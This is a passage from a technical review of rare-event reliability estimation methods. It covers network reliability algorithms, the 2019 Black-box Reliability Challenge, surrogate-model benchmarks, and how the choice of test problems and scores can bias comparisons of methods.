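In the first row, q is too large for three terms to suffice. In the other rows, the formula's value lies within the 95% confidence interval of the simulation estimate and is more accurate than that estimate.

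### Approximate zero-variance sampling for networks

Tuffin's estimates come from a method that *Approximate Zero-Variance Importance Sampling for Static Network Reliability Estimation* introduced in 2011. The method draws the links one at a time. Before each draw, it finds the most likely remaining cut in two cases, one in which the link fails and one in which it works. If these cuts have probabilities c₀ and c₁, the method makes the link fail with probability

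qc₀ / [qc₀ + (1 − q)c₁]

Suppose the first link touches one of the chosen nodes of the dodecahedron. If it fails, the other two links at that node form a cut, and both fail with probability q². If it works, the most likely cut is the three links at the other chosen node, which all fail with probability q³. The formula gives the first link a failure probability of 1/(2 − q), so it fails in about half of all runs. When it fails, the other two links at that node will almost certainly fail too. The runs therefore divide about evenly between the two most likely ways to disconnect the network.

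The method's relative error always stays bounded as q goes to zero, and on the dodecahedron that error goes to zero. A run takes about 16 times as long as a plain Monte Carlo run. Tuffin tests two ways of using the series and parallel rules to reduce computing time and the error of a single run. For q = 10⁻³, simplifying the network after each draw helps only slightly, but simplifying it before each draw, once for each possible state of the link, roughly halves both the error and the time.

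The method works less well when the reason u is small is that the network has many alternative paths. Tuffin tests a family of networks with more and more paths, and raises q so that u stays near 10⁻⁸. The relative error of one run rises from 0.33 in the smallest network to 44 in the largest, where q is 0.655. The most likely cut in the largest network has a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁷, so it gives almost no information about u. Mixing the approximation based on the most likely cut with one based on the most likely working path works better. On a transport network of the Uruguayan telecommunications company ANTEL with q = 10⁻⁴, the mixture reduces the relative error of one run from 109 to about 3.

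### Permutation Monte Carlo

Permutation Monte Carlo treats the static network as one that changes over time. All links start failed, and each is repaired after an exponentially distributed time with rate −ln q, so it is still down at time 1 with probability q. Vaisman, Kroese and Gertsbakh (2016) describe the steps in *Splitting Sequential Monte Carlo for Efficient Unreliability Estimation of Highly Reliable Networks*.

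1. Draw the order in which the links come back.
2. Add the links in this order until the two chosen nodes are connected, and note which repair connects them.
3. Compute the exact probability that this repair happens after time 1. Given the order, the waiting times between repairs are independent exponential variables with known rates.
4. Average this probability over many orders.

This method is a form of conditional Monte Carlo. It samples the order in which links are repaired and, given that order, accounts for the repair times by exact calculation. For two parallel links, the first repair always connects the nodes, so every draw gives the exact answer, q². Lomonosov's turnip, a refinement of the method, discards links whose ends are already connected.

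If all links have the same q, every order is equally likely whatever the value of q. A fixed network has finitely many orders, so the relative error stays bounded as q goes to zero. The bound depends on how many of the orders are useful, which can be calculated for a variant of the dodecahedron that Botev and colleagues tested. There, the 18 nodes other than the two chosen ones can also fail, and each of the 48 links and nodes fails with a probability of about λ. To isolate a chosen node, either the link or the node at its other end must fail for each of the node's three links. That gives 2³ = 8 combinations for each of the two chosen nodes, so u is about 16λ³.

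For small λ, a draw contributes significantly only if the last three repairs form one of these 16 combinations. There are 17,296 possible sets of three, so about one draw in 1,081 contributes significantly. The relative variance of a single draw should therefore be about 1,080. Botev and colleagues observed values between 1,044 and 1,090 for λ = 10⁻⁷.

### Larger networks and generalised splitting

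Three dodecahedra that share only the two chosen nodes make a harder test. The network is disconnected only if all three copies are, so u is exactly the cube of the value for one dodecahedron. When each link fails with probability 10⁻², this formula gives 8.76 × 10⁻¹⁸, and Tuffin's zero-variance approximation gives 8.77 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Permutation Monte Carlo does not work on the version with failing nodes. A repair order is now useful only if its last nine repairs form one of 16³ sets, out of 5.7 × 10¹³ possible sets, which happens about once in 14 billion draws. The table gives Botev and colleagues' results from a million runs each, with the reported relative errors in brackets.

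| Method | One dodecahedron, λ = 10⁻³ | One dodecahedron, λ = 10⁻⁷ | Three in parallel, λ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from counting cuts | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Permutation Monte Carlo | 1.60 × 10⁻⁸ (3.2%) | 1.66 × 10⁻²⁰ (3.2%) | 6.1 × 10⁻³⁴ (99%) |
| Turnip | 1.58 × 10⁻⁸ (1.7%) | 1.58 × 10⁻²⁰ (1.8%) | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁹ (75%) |
| Generalised splitting | 1.59 × 10⁻⁸ (0.7%) | 1.59 × 10⁻²⁰ (1.2%) | 4.13 × 10⁻²⁴ (1.3%) |

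*Static Network Reliability Estimation via Generalized Splitting* applied generalised splitting to networks in 2013. The method uses the same repair times but keeps their values as well as their order. Its levels are times between 0 and 1, chosen so that a network still disconnected at one level has about an even chance of being disconnected at the next. The algorithm copies the samples that reach a level and redraws their repair times one by one. If repairing a link by that level would connect the two nodes, the new repair time must be later. Otherwise the algorithm draws it without restriction. The two nodes therefore stay disconnected at that level.

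The extra steps make generalised splitting slower. On one dodecahedron with λ = 10⁻⁷, it took 982 seconds, compared with 44 for the turnip method, which reached a given accuracy about ten times faster. On the three dodecahedra, however, only splitting gave a usable answer.

Botev and colleagues also used square grids, with two opposite corners as the chosen nodes. A corner has only two links, so counting cuts gives u ≈ 8λ² for any reasonably large grid. For a 20 × 20 grid with λ = 10⁻⁵, this is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Two versions of permutation Monte Carlo gave estimates of 6.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.34 × 10⁻⁹ from 100,000 draws, the values that one and two useful draws, respectively, would produce.

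Even generalised splitting reported too small an error in one case, on a 40 × 40 grid. For λ = 10⁻¹⁰, one version of the method gave 5.0 × 10⁻²⁰ with a reported error of 12%, but the correct value is 8 × 10⁻²⁰. Botev and colleagues noticed that their two versions disagreed, repeated the test with ten times as many runs, and got 7.7 × 10⁻²⁰ from both.

### Links of unequal quality

Permutation Monte Carlo can be ineffective even in tiny networks if the links have unequal failure probabilities, for much the same reason that simple failure biasing is ineffective when components do. Botev and colleagues give an example with four links, in which one link is indispensable and fails with probability about ε². Two others each fail with probability about ε, and the network is disconnected if both are down. Each of these two cases contributes about ε², so the probability u that the network is disconnected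 is about 2ε².

Some versions of the method draw the order in which links fail instead of the order in which they are repaired. The two weaker links then nearly always fail first, so the simulation misses the other route to failure. For ε = 10⁻⁸, a million draws gave exactly half the true value, with an observed variance of zero. Drawing the order of repairs avoids the problem here because the repair rates, −ln ε² and −ln ε, differ only by a factor of two however small ε becomes.

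Methods that sample the order in which links are repaired also fail when the links' failure probabilities differ more widely. Vaisman and colleagues gave the five links around one face of the dodecahedron a small failure probability q and all other links ½, then estimated the probability that two neighbouring nodes on that face are disconnected. For q = 10⁻¹⁵, the turnip method gave 6.4 × 10⁻³¹ with a reported error of 58%. Their own method, which combines the turnip with splitting, gave 3.24 × 10⁻³⁰ with a reported error of 5%.

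In their clearest example, two nodes are joined by one direct link and 50 separate two-link routes, and each of the 101 links fails with the same probability q. The series and parallel rules give u = q[1 − (1 − q)²]⁵⁰, which is 8.66 × 10⁻³⁸ for q = 0.1. The turnip method usually gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁴³. In a typical draw, the nodes are connected after about 12 repairs, but nearly all of u comes from repair orders that need more than 40, and those orders have a probability below 10⁻⁶. Vaisman and colleagues calculate that the turnip would need about 10¹⁴ draws for a relative error of 10%. Their combined method gave 8.67 × 10⁻³⁸ with a reported error of 2.5%.

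### Karger's scheme

All these guarantees concern a fixed network whose links become more reliable. In 1995 Karger found an algorithm for estimating the probability that all nodes stay connected, with a guarantee that also covers growing networks. The algorithm is a fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme, which means that it achieves any relative error the user chooses, with high probability, in time polynomial in the size of the network and the inverse of the error.

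Karger's algorithm uses plain Monte Carlo when disconnection is not very rare, because it is fast enough in that case. When disconnection is rare, nearly all of its probability comes from the smallest cuts and those only slightly larger, and there are few enough of these to list. The algorithm then uses an earlier method by Karp and Luby to estimate the probability that at least one listed cut fails. That method treats the cuts in the same way as Au and Beck's estimator treats the time steps of a linear oscillator.

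The guarantee does not apply to the standard benchmark with two chosen nodes, because the number of important cuts between them can grow exponentially with network size. As of 2016, Vaisman and colleagues knew of no such scheme for general networks in which only some nodes must stay connected.

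## Blind competitions and large comparisons of methods

A researcher who tests a new method on a problem with a known answer can keep adjusting the method until it gives the right answer. Researchers also tend to compare a new method with only one or two others, on two or three problems. Larger comparisons include more methods and problems, and blind competitions hide the answers from the people running the methods.

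Engelund and Rackwitz (1993) made an early comparison of several methods in *A benchmark study on importance sampling techniques in structural reliability*. Melchers and Li (1994) published a four-page paper under the same title in the same journal, apparently a discussion of the study. More recently, Tabandeh, Jia and Gardoni (2022) assessed this family of methods in *A review and assessment of importance sampling methods for reliability analysis*. But benchmark studies have usually covered only a few selected approaches, as Song and Kawai (2023) observe in *Monte Carlo and variance reduction methods for structural reliability analysis*. In the Innsbruck study, several groups worked on the same structures, but the details of those structures were public.

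### The 2019 Black-box Reliability Challenge

TNO's Black-box Reliability Challenge, which ran from 28 March to 4 December 2019, was the first competition in structural reliability to hide the limit-state functions. The organisers' reasons, given in the *Introduction* to Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019, were that earlier comparisons disclosed only final results and let analysts explore each problem in ways that would be unrealistic in practice. They modelled the challenge on a series of similar competitions in optimisation.

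The functions ran on TNO's server. A participant sent values for the input variables, and the server returned the value of g. There were 16 problems with a single limit-state function and 11 system problems with several, and each participant could evaluate each problem at most 10,000 times. With 10,000 samples, plain Monte Carlo has a relative error of about 6% on RP53, where p is 3.1 × 10⁻², but on the rarest problems it will almost certainly produce no failures.

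For the system problems, the server returned the values of each component function and of the whole system, but the organisers did not say how the components combined. Participants could often work this out from the values. In an example in *Server interaction*, part of the challenge's documentation, the components have values of 2.32 and 5.76 and the system has a value of 2.32, as a series system would.

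Some functions contained iterative calculations that could fail to converge, in which case the server returned an undefined value. For the single-function problems, Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019 guaranteed that this would not happen at any reasonable input where the system was safe. An undefined value at a reasonable input therefore meant failure, and a program that discarded such points would have underestimated p. The organisers gave no such guarantee for the system problems.

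According to *Participation*, the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019 allowed one registration per person and forbade participants to share results or evaluations. But participants could download the input distributions of every problem, according to *Frequently asked questions*, so they knew how many variables each problem had. Some functions also came from published papers. Someone who recognised RP111 from a few evaluations could have found its formula in Breitung's work and computed the answer by integration.

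The safeguards were weaker for RP33, which the challenge's list of problems includes both as a system problem and as a tutorial exercise. The tutorial had no limit on evaluations, so anyone who noticed that the two were the same could have simulated RP33 as many times as they liked. Nothing in the published material suggests that anyone did this or looked up a formula.

The challenge also tested teams rather than fixed algorithms. Participants could look at the returned values, change the settings or switch methods, and continue with the remaining evaluations. Engineers work in much the same way, but a good result therefore does not show how the method would perform without supervision.

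### What the organisers published

*Results*, from the Black-box Reliability Challenge 2019, presents the outcome in three plots. One compares the submitted reliability indices with the reference values, which appear as horizontal lines. The other two, one for each set of problems, also show how many evaluations each answer took. The participants are anonymous.

The organisers also released the functions, the reference solutions and the server code. The page has no table of submitted values, no ranking, and no key matching the plotted points to methods. Participants described their algorithms at a workshop in Delft in February 2020, and the page lists a short report and journal papers as planned. The server logged every request, so the organisers could have shown how each team reached its answer, but the page does not list the logs as released.

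The plots are also misleading if their reference lines are wrong. TNO's repository lists a reliability index of 3.57 for RP31, but the correct value is 2.72. If the organisers drew the line at the listed value, a correct answer would appear far below it. The listed values for RP14 and RP25 would cause similar problems.

### Surrogate models that choose their own data

Moustapha and colleagues at ETH Zurich entered the challenge with a method that runs its simulations on a surrogate model and uses evaluations of the true g to improve that surrogate. In this approach, called active learning, the current surrogate determines where to evaluate g next. The team describes the procedure as a loop.

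1. Evaluate g at a small set of well-spread points. The team used two points per variable, and at least ten.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the evaluations made so far.
3. Estimate the failure probability by simulation on the surrogate.
4. Stop if the estimate meets a convergence rule.
5. Otherwise, choose the simulated sample at which a new evaluation would be most useful, evaluate g there and return to step 2.

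The user can choose each of the loop's four parts separately: the surrogate, the simulation method, the learning function (the rule for selecting new points) and the stopping rule. The ETH entry combined PC-Kriging, subset simulation, the learning function U and a stopping rule with two conditions.

Kriging, also called Gaussian process modelling, treats g as a random function whose values at nearby points are correlated. After a few evaluations, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for g at every other point, with σ small near points already evaluated. PC-Kriging adds a polynomial to model the overall trend of g and uses Kriging for the local deviations. The polynomial can help a great deal on RP107, for example, because g is linear if it is written as 5√10 minus the sum of the ten variables. It then has only 11 coefficients, so the first 20 evaluations are enough to determine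 it everywhere.

The learning function is

U = |μ|/σ

and the algorithm evaluates g where U is smallest. The surrogate only has to predict the sign of g correctly, and the probability that it gets the sign wrong at a given point is Φ(−U). Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2 at one point, and 3 with a standard deviation of 3 at another. The first point is closer to the predicted boundary, but its U is 2 and its chance of a wrong sign is 2.3%. The other point has a U of 1 and a chance of 16%, so the algorithm evaluates g there.

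The surrogate is so fast that the team could run subset simulation with 100,000 samples per level and a fraction of 0.25, a setting they call "overkill". At p = 10⁻⁶ this takes ten levels and close to a million surrogate evaluations. If all the samples were independent, the relative error would be about 1.7%, compared with 23% for the more usual 1,000 samples per level and a fraction of 0.1.

The stopping rule computes the reliability index β with the surrogate's mean, and again with the mean shifted up and down by two standard deviations. The algorithm stops when, twice in a row, the two shifted values differ by no more than 1% of β and β has changed by no more than 0.5% since the previous round. At β = 5, the 1% limit allows the upper bound on p to be about 30% above the lower one.

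### The claim of 24 wins out of 27

Moustapha and colleagues write in their conclusion that their approach was the most efficient on 24 of the 27 challenge problems. In Appendix A, they make the stronger claim that it was both the most accurate and the most efficient on those 24, among entries from nine research groups. They do not name the other three problems in either place.

The team made this count itself, and the appendix gives no numerical criterion for it. It does not specify how close to the reference an answer had to be, or how the team weighed accuracy against the number of evaluations. Sudret and colleagues come closest to giving a criterion in their lecture, where they describe the best entries in the plots as "on the line / to the left", meaning close to the reference value with few evaluations. They also note that a participant could have several points or none on a given problem.

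The paper reproduces the organisers' plots with arrows marking the team's answers, so readers can check the count by eye but not numerically. The claim is plausible, since a surrogate can often use a few hundred evaluations where direct simulation takes thousands. But it rests on a competitor's reading of a plot, and the organisers' results page doesn't confirm or contradict it.

It is also unclear when the team chose its method. The paper says that the team entered the challenge with the combination highlighted by its benchmark and applied it "blindly". But 11 of the benchmark's 20 problems are challenge functions, which only the organisers knew until they announced the results on 20 December 2019, more than two weeks after the competition closed. The team therefore cannot have used the published benchmark to choose the method for its entry.

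The entry could still have been blind. The team had to submit its answers before the functions became public, and PC-Kriging, subset simulation and the learning function U were all in the literature by 2016. An earlier benchmark on other problems may also have guided the choice of method. But the benchmark is weaker as separate evidence for the method, because the team had already tried the method on the 11 challenge functions and could see how well it had done before it could include them in the benchmark.

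### A comparison of 41 strategies

The benchmark is much better documented than the challenge. Moustapha and colleagues combined two surrogates with three simulation methods, two learning functions and three stopping rules, which gives 36 strategies. Three more strategies used a purely polynomial surrogate with its own learning function. The team also ran subset simulation and importance sampling without a surrogate. They repeated each analysis 15 times, or 10 times for the problem with a hundred variables. Within each repeat, all strategies used the same random seeds, which makes the comparison less subject to chance.

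They ranked the strategies by three scores.

- **Relative error of the reliability index.** This is the distance between the estimated and the reference β, divided by the reference.
- **Number of evaluations of g.** Any run with a relative error in β of more than 5% ranks last, however few evaluations it used.
- **A combined score, Δ.** This is the relative error multiplied by the number of evaluations, divided by the median number of evaluations for that problem.

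No strategy was best on every problem or by every score. The top strategy by each of the three scores used PC-Kriging with subset simulation, but the learning functions and stopping rules differed. The best strategy by number of evaluations used the expected feasibility function, a learning function that favours points likely to lie very close to the boundary, and stopped as soon as β was stable. In 69% of runs it needed less than twice as many evaluations as the acceptable strategy that used the fewest, and in 88% less than five times as many. The best strategy by relative error was the combination from the challenge, with U and the two-part stopping rule. The team recommends this combination when nothing is known about the problem, although they found that using both stopping conditions was not noticeably better than using one.

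The best choice also depended on the problem. Kriging without a polynomial, the most common surrogate in the literature, did poorly on problems with 20 or more variables, where the purely polynomial surrogate did better. Stopping rules that depend on the surrogate's standard deviation also worked poorly on these problems, because adding points hardly reduces that deviation. Nearly all methods did worse when β was above 3.5.

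The two direct methods ranked last by number of evaluations and by Δ. By relative error, more than half of the surrogate strategies beat them. The team concludes that using a surrogate has essentially no drawbacks. The comparison is fair if only evaluations of g matter, but direct subset simulation used 1,000 samples per level, while the surrogate strategies used 100,000.

The formula for Δ also penalizes direct simulation for using more samples. The error of a sampling method is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many evaluations halve the error but double Δ, which makes the method look worse. Multiplying the number of evaluations by the square of the error would remove this effect.

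Sudret and Marelli had helped develop PC-Kriging, so the team was comparing its own surrogate with others. This does not make the result wrong, and anyone can rerun or extend the comparison because the team released its code and examples with UQLab, its software package.

### What a 5% error in the reliability index means

All three scores measure accuracy by β rather than p. Participants in the challenge also submitted reliability indices, and the organisers plotted them on that scale. Measuring by β makes errors look much smaller than they are in p, because p falls roughly as exp(−β²/2). If an estimate of β is too low by a small fraction δ, the estimate of p is too high by a factor of about exp(δβ²). The next table gives the exact effect on p of underestimating β by 5%.

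| Correct β | Correct p | Estimated β | Estimated p | Overestimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28 × 10⁻² | 1.90 | 2.87 × 10⁻² | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2.85 | 2.19 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.80 | 7.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.75 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 times |

A 5% limit is therefore fairly strict for common failures but very loose for the rare ones these methods are designed for. On RP111, FORM with one tangent plane gives a probability that is 64% too low, but it would pass because its reliability index is 5.00 instead of 4.80, an error of 4.2%.

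Even plain Monte Carlo often meets the 5% limit on error in the reliability index β. On RP14, where the failure probability p is 7.7 × 10⁻⁴, a run of 10,000 samples produces about eight failures and estimates p with a relative standard error of 36%. About 86% of such runs would still meet the limit.

In their lecture, Sudret and colleagues say that surrogate methods give accurate estimates of the failure probability, "not of β !", with around a hundred evaluations. The benchmark only partly supports this. The median error in β was below 1% for most problems, but a 1% error in β corresponds to an error in the failure probability of about 10% at β = 3 and 30% at β = 5.

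Near β = 0, the relative error in β instead overstates the error in the failure probability p. The printed formula of RP55, one of the system problems, gives a failure probability of 0.56 and a reliability index of −0.15. An estimate of −0.16 would be 7% off in β but less than 1% off in p.

Scoring by the relative error of p penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 900%, one ten times too low has an error of 90%, and a method that always returns zero has an error of only 100%. A score based on the logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the true value treats both directions equally, and a given score corresponds to the same factor of error however small p is. The tests of directional subset simulation used a score of this kind. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, as is the error in β, so a benchmark has to report such runs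 separately.

### Failures of the sampler

To find out why some strategies failed, Moustapha and colleagues ran the three simulation methods directly on the true functions, with the same large settings they had used on the surrogates. Plain Monte Carlo, with at most ten million samples, failed on RP107, RP111 and the six-variable oscillator. Importance sampling centred on one design point failed on four problems, including RP111, which has four regions, and RP63, which has a hundred variables. They list no failures for subset simulation.

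Since these methods failed even with perfect knowledge of g, a better surrogate could not have prevented the failure of strategies that used them. The paper concludes that the surrogate was never the main cause of failure, while the lecture limits this claim to "most cases". The lecture's wording fits the evidence better, because the test shows that the simulation method alone was enough to cause these failures but does not measure how much error the surrogates added on problems where the simulation method worked.

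Plain Monte Carlo failed predictably, because ten million samples contain on average only three failures for RP107, eight for RP111 and three or four for the oscillator. RP28's absence from the list is more surprising, since its failure probability of 1.31 × 10⁻⁷ is even lower. The scoring may explain this. A run with exactly one failure gives an estimate of 10⁻⁷, which is 24% too low, but the error in β is only 0.98%, just within the team's 1% limit for this test.

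The success of subset simulation is least certain for the oscillator, because the reference value there also came from subset simulation. An error that both runs shared would have gone unnoticed.

The large settings probably explain much of subset simulation's success. On RP110, Breitung's two-region problem, a run with 500 samples per level often loses the region that matters. With 100,000 samples per level and a fraction of 0.25, about 160 of the survivors at the level where this happens would lie toward that region, so the run would be very unlikely to lose it.

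This only helps if the surrogate has the right shape in that direction. The algorithm picks its new points from samples it generated with the surrogate, so if the surrogate wrongly predicts, with low uncertainty, that a distant region is safe, the simulation will not reach that region and the algorithm will not evaluate g there. Both conditions of the stopping rule can then hold while the estimate is wrong. Moustapha, Parisi and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning and global sensitivity* that stopping when β is stable does not guarantee convergence to the true failure probability, although they consider this criterion robust enough in practice.

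They also write that active learning is still less efficient for systems than for single functions. The minimum of several smooth functions has sharp edges, which a smooth surrogate fits badly. Their new method therefore fits a separate surrogate to each component and groups the most informative samples into clusters, so each round adds points in several failure regions.

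## How the choice of test problems biases comparisons

A comparison of methods can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Researchers may tune a new method on the same functions they use to evaluate it, choose problems that suit it, run competing methods with poor settings, or choose the performance measure after seeing the results. They can do all of this without bad intentions. For example, someone who develops a method on the four-branch function will naturally fix whatever goes wrong there.

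### How much one constant can change

A system from the section on test functions shows how much the choice of problem can affect results. Its limit-state function g is the smaller of 5 − u₁ and c(4 + u₂), where c is a positive constant. Changing c affects how well subset simulation works but not which inputs fail. With c = 10, most runs lose the main failure region at the first level. The table adds results for smaller values of c, again with 500 samples per level and a fraction of 0.1.

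| c | Chance of losing the main region at the first level |
|---|---|
| 2 | below 0.1% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 93% |

A researcher could publish the case c = 10 to argue for replacing subset simulation, or c = 2 to defend it, and either way would report correct results on a problem with an exact answer.

In *Asymptotic subset simulation*, Rashki, Faes and colleagues test their method on the Metaball function, which an earlier paper had proposed as a counterexample to subset simulation. Standard subset simulation underestimates the failure probability by a factor of 58, while the new method underestimates it by 19% and uses fewer than half as many evaluations. Unusually, the paper also has a section on problems where other methods do better. On one of them, a parabola, a competing method needs 1,348 evaluations, compared with 2,352 for the new method.

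### What the 20-problem set contains

Large problem sets reduce this bias, but their composition still matters. Of the 20 problems that Moustapha and colleagues used to rank their strategies, eight have two variables, five have 20 or more, and none has more than 100. Four have failure probabilities below 10⁻⁶ and the other 16 have probabilities above 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the set leaves out the range between them, which includes many of the probabilities structural engineers care about.

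It also has no problem that combines a rare failure with many variables. The four problems with the rarest failures have at most ten variables, and the five with 20 or more variables all have failure probabilities above 2 × 10⁻⁴. The paper gives separate recommendations for many variables and for rare failures, but its results cannot show whether either recommendation holds for problems with both.

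Each recommendation is also based on few problems. The advice to use a purely polynomial surrogate for 20 or more variables comes from five problems, and one of them, RP63, has a limit-state function that is itself a quadratic polynomial.

### Fifteen strategies on six problems

dos Santos and Beck (2014), in *A benchmark study on intelligent sampling techniques in Monte Carlo simulation*, noted how few rivals and problems most papers on new sampling methods include, and compared five methods themselves: plain Monte Carlo, importance sampling centred on design points, subset simulation and two extrapolation methods. Asymptotic sampling increases the standard deviations of the inputs until failures are common, estimates the reliability index at several such levels, and extrapolates back to the original problem. Enhanced sampling makes the failure criterion easier to meet instead, so the same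 samples serve for every level.

They combined each method with three ways of drawing random numbers, for 15 strategies in total. They tested these on six problems but had space to publish results for only three. The table shows the range of errors across the three ways of drawing random numbers.

| Problem | Samples | Importance sampling | Subset simulation | Enhanced sampling | Asymptotic sampling |
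|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with six variables | 2,300 | 19–30% | 5–61% | 51–315% | no estimate |
| Truss | 3,700 | 2–5% | 4–40% | 40–445% | 241–1,991% |
| Steel tower | 14,800 | below 1% | 1–79% | 21–51% | 24–146% |

Neither dos Santos nor Beck had invented any of these methods (the Beck who co-developed subset simulation is a different person), but the settings were still unequal. Asymptotic sampling had to divide its samples among five levels, while enhanced sampling could use 100 levels without extra samples. dos Santos and Beck acknowledge that the small number of levels may explain why asymptotic sampling did badly. The sample sizes also suited subset simulation. With 500 samples at the first level and 450 new ones at each of four more, it uses exactly 2,300, and the other two totals fit it in the same way.

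For the steel tower, the reference value of 1.096 × 10⁻⁴ is the same as the result of one importance sampling run. The method's tiny errors on this problem therefore show mainly that its runs agree with each other. Plain Monte Carlo gave estimates between 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, with reported errors of 26% to 30%.

On the six-variable formula, the importance sampling estimates had a reported relative error of about 6% but were 19% to 30% too low, and the bias remained with up to a million samples. A uniformly distributed variable is probably part of the cause. The sampler keeps each variable's distribution type but moves its mean to the design point. For the uniform variable, this lowers the upper limit, so the sampler never draws the highest original values, where some failures occur. By a rough calculation, this omits about a tenth of the failure probability.

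With the printed inputs, the system in this example fails about 99% of the time, so readers would have trouble reproducing the published reference failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the mean and standard deviation of the second variable by 1,000 gives about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

### Three recent papers

Three hand-picked papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate more recent practice, but they cannot show how common each practice is. One is the paper on asymptotic subset simulation. The other two, *An Efficient Multiple-Point Active Kriging Method for Reliability Assessment* (Gouda, Battisti and colleagues, 2026) and *Parallel active learning reliability analysis* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), propose active learning methods based on Kriging. The count of rival methods excludes plain Monte Carlo.

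| Paper | Test problems | Rivals per problem | Rivals' results | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gouda and colleagues | three functions of two variables | 2 to 4 | copied from earlier papers | 10 or 25 |
| Zhou and colleagues | four-branch function in two versions, truss, concrete frame | 3 to 10 | some copied, some rerun | 10 |
| Rashki and colleagues | Metaball function, parabola, oscillator with 1,501 variables, ten-storey frame | 2 to 4 | some copied, some rerun | none stated |

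Most of these papers compare more than the one or two competing methods that dos Santos and Beck had found to be usual, but they use hardly any more test problems. Zhou and colleagues use only problems with failure probabilities between 1 × 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻³, and they admit that their method may underperform at about 10⁻⁵ and below.

Two of the papers show how easily the choice of settings can depend on the test problem. In Gouda and colleagues' first example, their method needed 15.4 evaluations on average, compared with 26.4 for the method they built on. But their method started with ten evaluations and the older one with 19, which accounts for nine of the 11 evaluations saved. They argue that their method depends less on its starting points, which may be true, but they did not run the older method from ten.

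Rashki and colleagues extrapolate with several formulas and average the results. The user can drop a formula that disagrees strongly with the others, and can make failure easier in a different way for each problem. On a test problem, the user makes these choices already knowing the right answer.

### Copied results and imprecise references

When a paper copies a rival method's published result instead of rerunning the method, the two programs may not be solving the same problem. For the parabola, Rashki and colleagues copy a reference value of 3.54 × 10⁻⁴ and the results of two rival methods from an earlier paper. They add in a footnote that their own plain Monte Carlo runs, with two and three million samples, gave 1.27 × 10⁻⁴. Integrating the printed function gives 3.46 × 10⁻⁴, which supports the copied value. Their program therefore probably used a different function, in which case the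 table compares methods on two different problems.

Some reference values are also too imprecise for the comparison. Gouda and colleagues report an error of 5.1% on a function with two failure regions, measured against a simulation of 120,000 samples that gave 3.35 × 10⁻³. That simulation itself has a relative error of about 5%. The exact value, from a single integral, is 3.48 × 10⁻³, so their estimate is only about 1% too high, and the imprecise reference made the new method look worse.

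For the concrete frame, Zhou and colleagues report errors of about 0.1% for their method and 3% to 25% for the other methods. The reference failure probability comes from 200,000 simulations with about 222 failures, so its relative error is 6.7%. Even a perfect method would typically differ from this reference by several per cent, so the comparison can't establish an accuracy of 0.1%. The other methods also all reached their limit of 200 evaluations.

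### Choosing the score afterwards

The same results can support different conclusions depending on how methods are scored. On the oscillator with 1,501 variables, the version of asymptotic subset simulation that needs fewer evaluations gives a failure probability of 1.17 × 10⁻⁶, about a sixth of the reference value. The paper's table also gives its reliability index as 4.57, compared with a reference of 4.35, an apparent error of only 5%. (An index of 4.57 corresponds to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, so one of the two printed numbers is wrong.) Standard subset simulation gave a probability 18% too high but needed nearly seven times as many evaluations. Rashki and colleagues conclude that the results confirm the robustness of their approach, but someone who scored methods by the error in failure probability would probably disagree.

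Dos Santos and Beck likewise write that subset simulation gave the best results on the six-variable formula, but its three errors average 35%, compared with 26% for importance sampling. In the 20-problem benchmark, the best stopping rule also depends on whether the score includes the number of evaluations. But Moustapha and colleagues published the rankings under all their scores, so readers can see the effect.

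Statisticians have studied the problem more directly. In 2013 Boulesteix and colleagues called for neutral comparison studies, carried out by researchers with no stake in any of the methods. Nießl and colleagues later reanalysed a benchmark of methods for predicting patients' survival under many combinations of datasets, scores and other design choices, and found that the methods' ranking could change considerably. These studies concern other kinds of methods, so they do not show how large the effect is in reliability engineering.

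### Why simple functions are still useful

Researchers should keep using simple test functions rather than replace them with realistic structures. A simple function can isolate one difficulty, as the constant c does, and it takes little enough computation to allow hundreds of repeats. Anyone can also check the answer. For example, a short integral was enough to test the reference probabilities for the parabola and the two-region function.

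Nobody can check the concrete frame this way. Its 200,000 simulations took 8.1 million seconds, or about 94 days, and reducing the reference error to 1% at the same speed would take more than 11 years. Tests on realistic structures can show that a method works with real engineering software, but they are poorly suited to measuring small differences in accuracy.

### Remedies and their limits

Hiding the test problems prevents participants from tuning their methods on the functions used for scoring. BBComp, a series of optimisation competitions held from 2015 to 2019, went much further than the 2019 reliability challenge. A typical track had 1,000 problems with 2 to 64 variables. Participants knew only the number of variables, their bounds and the number of evaluations allowed, and had a single attempt. The organisers also fixed the scoring rule in advance and stated that other ways of assessing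 the results would not affect who won.

But participants could use any method, including manual ones, and did not have to disclose it. The organisers describe the result as more a competition between participants than a comparison of algorithms. They released the functions in 2019, so those problems can no longer be used as hidden tests.

A reliability competition of this size would also need more preparation, because every problem needs a reference probability. An optimisation competition can rank entrants by the lowest value they find, without knowing the true minimum. For 1,000 formulas as fast to evaluate as RP31, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, plain Monte Carlo would take about three weeks to reach an error of 1%. For realistic structures, it would be infeasible.

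An easier protection is to vary the constants at random. An organiser could draw c between 1 and 10 for each run and report how often a method fails at each value, so that no author could pick a convenient one. A formula would still give the exact failure probability. However, varying the constants does not add new kinds of difficulty. A method designed to search along the coordinate axes would do well at every value of c but might still fail if the axes were rotated.

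Independent evaluators have less reason to favour one method, but dos Santos and Beck's study shows that they can still choose better settings for some methods than for others. Evaluators could ask each method's developers to fix its settings before the developers see the test problems.

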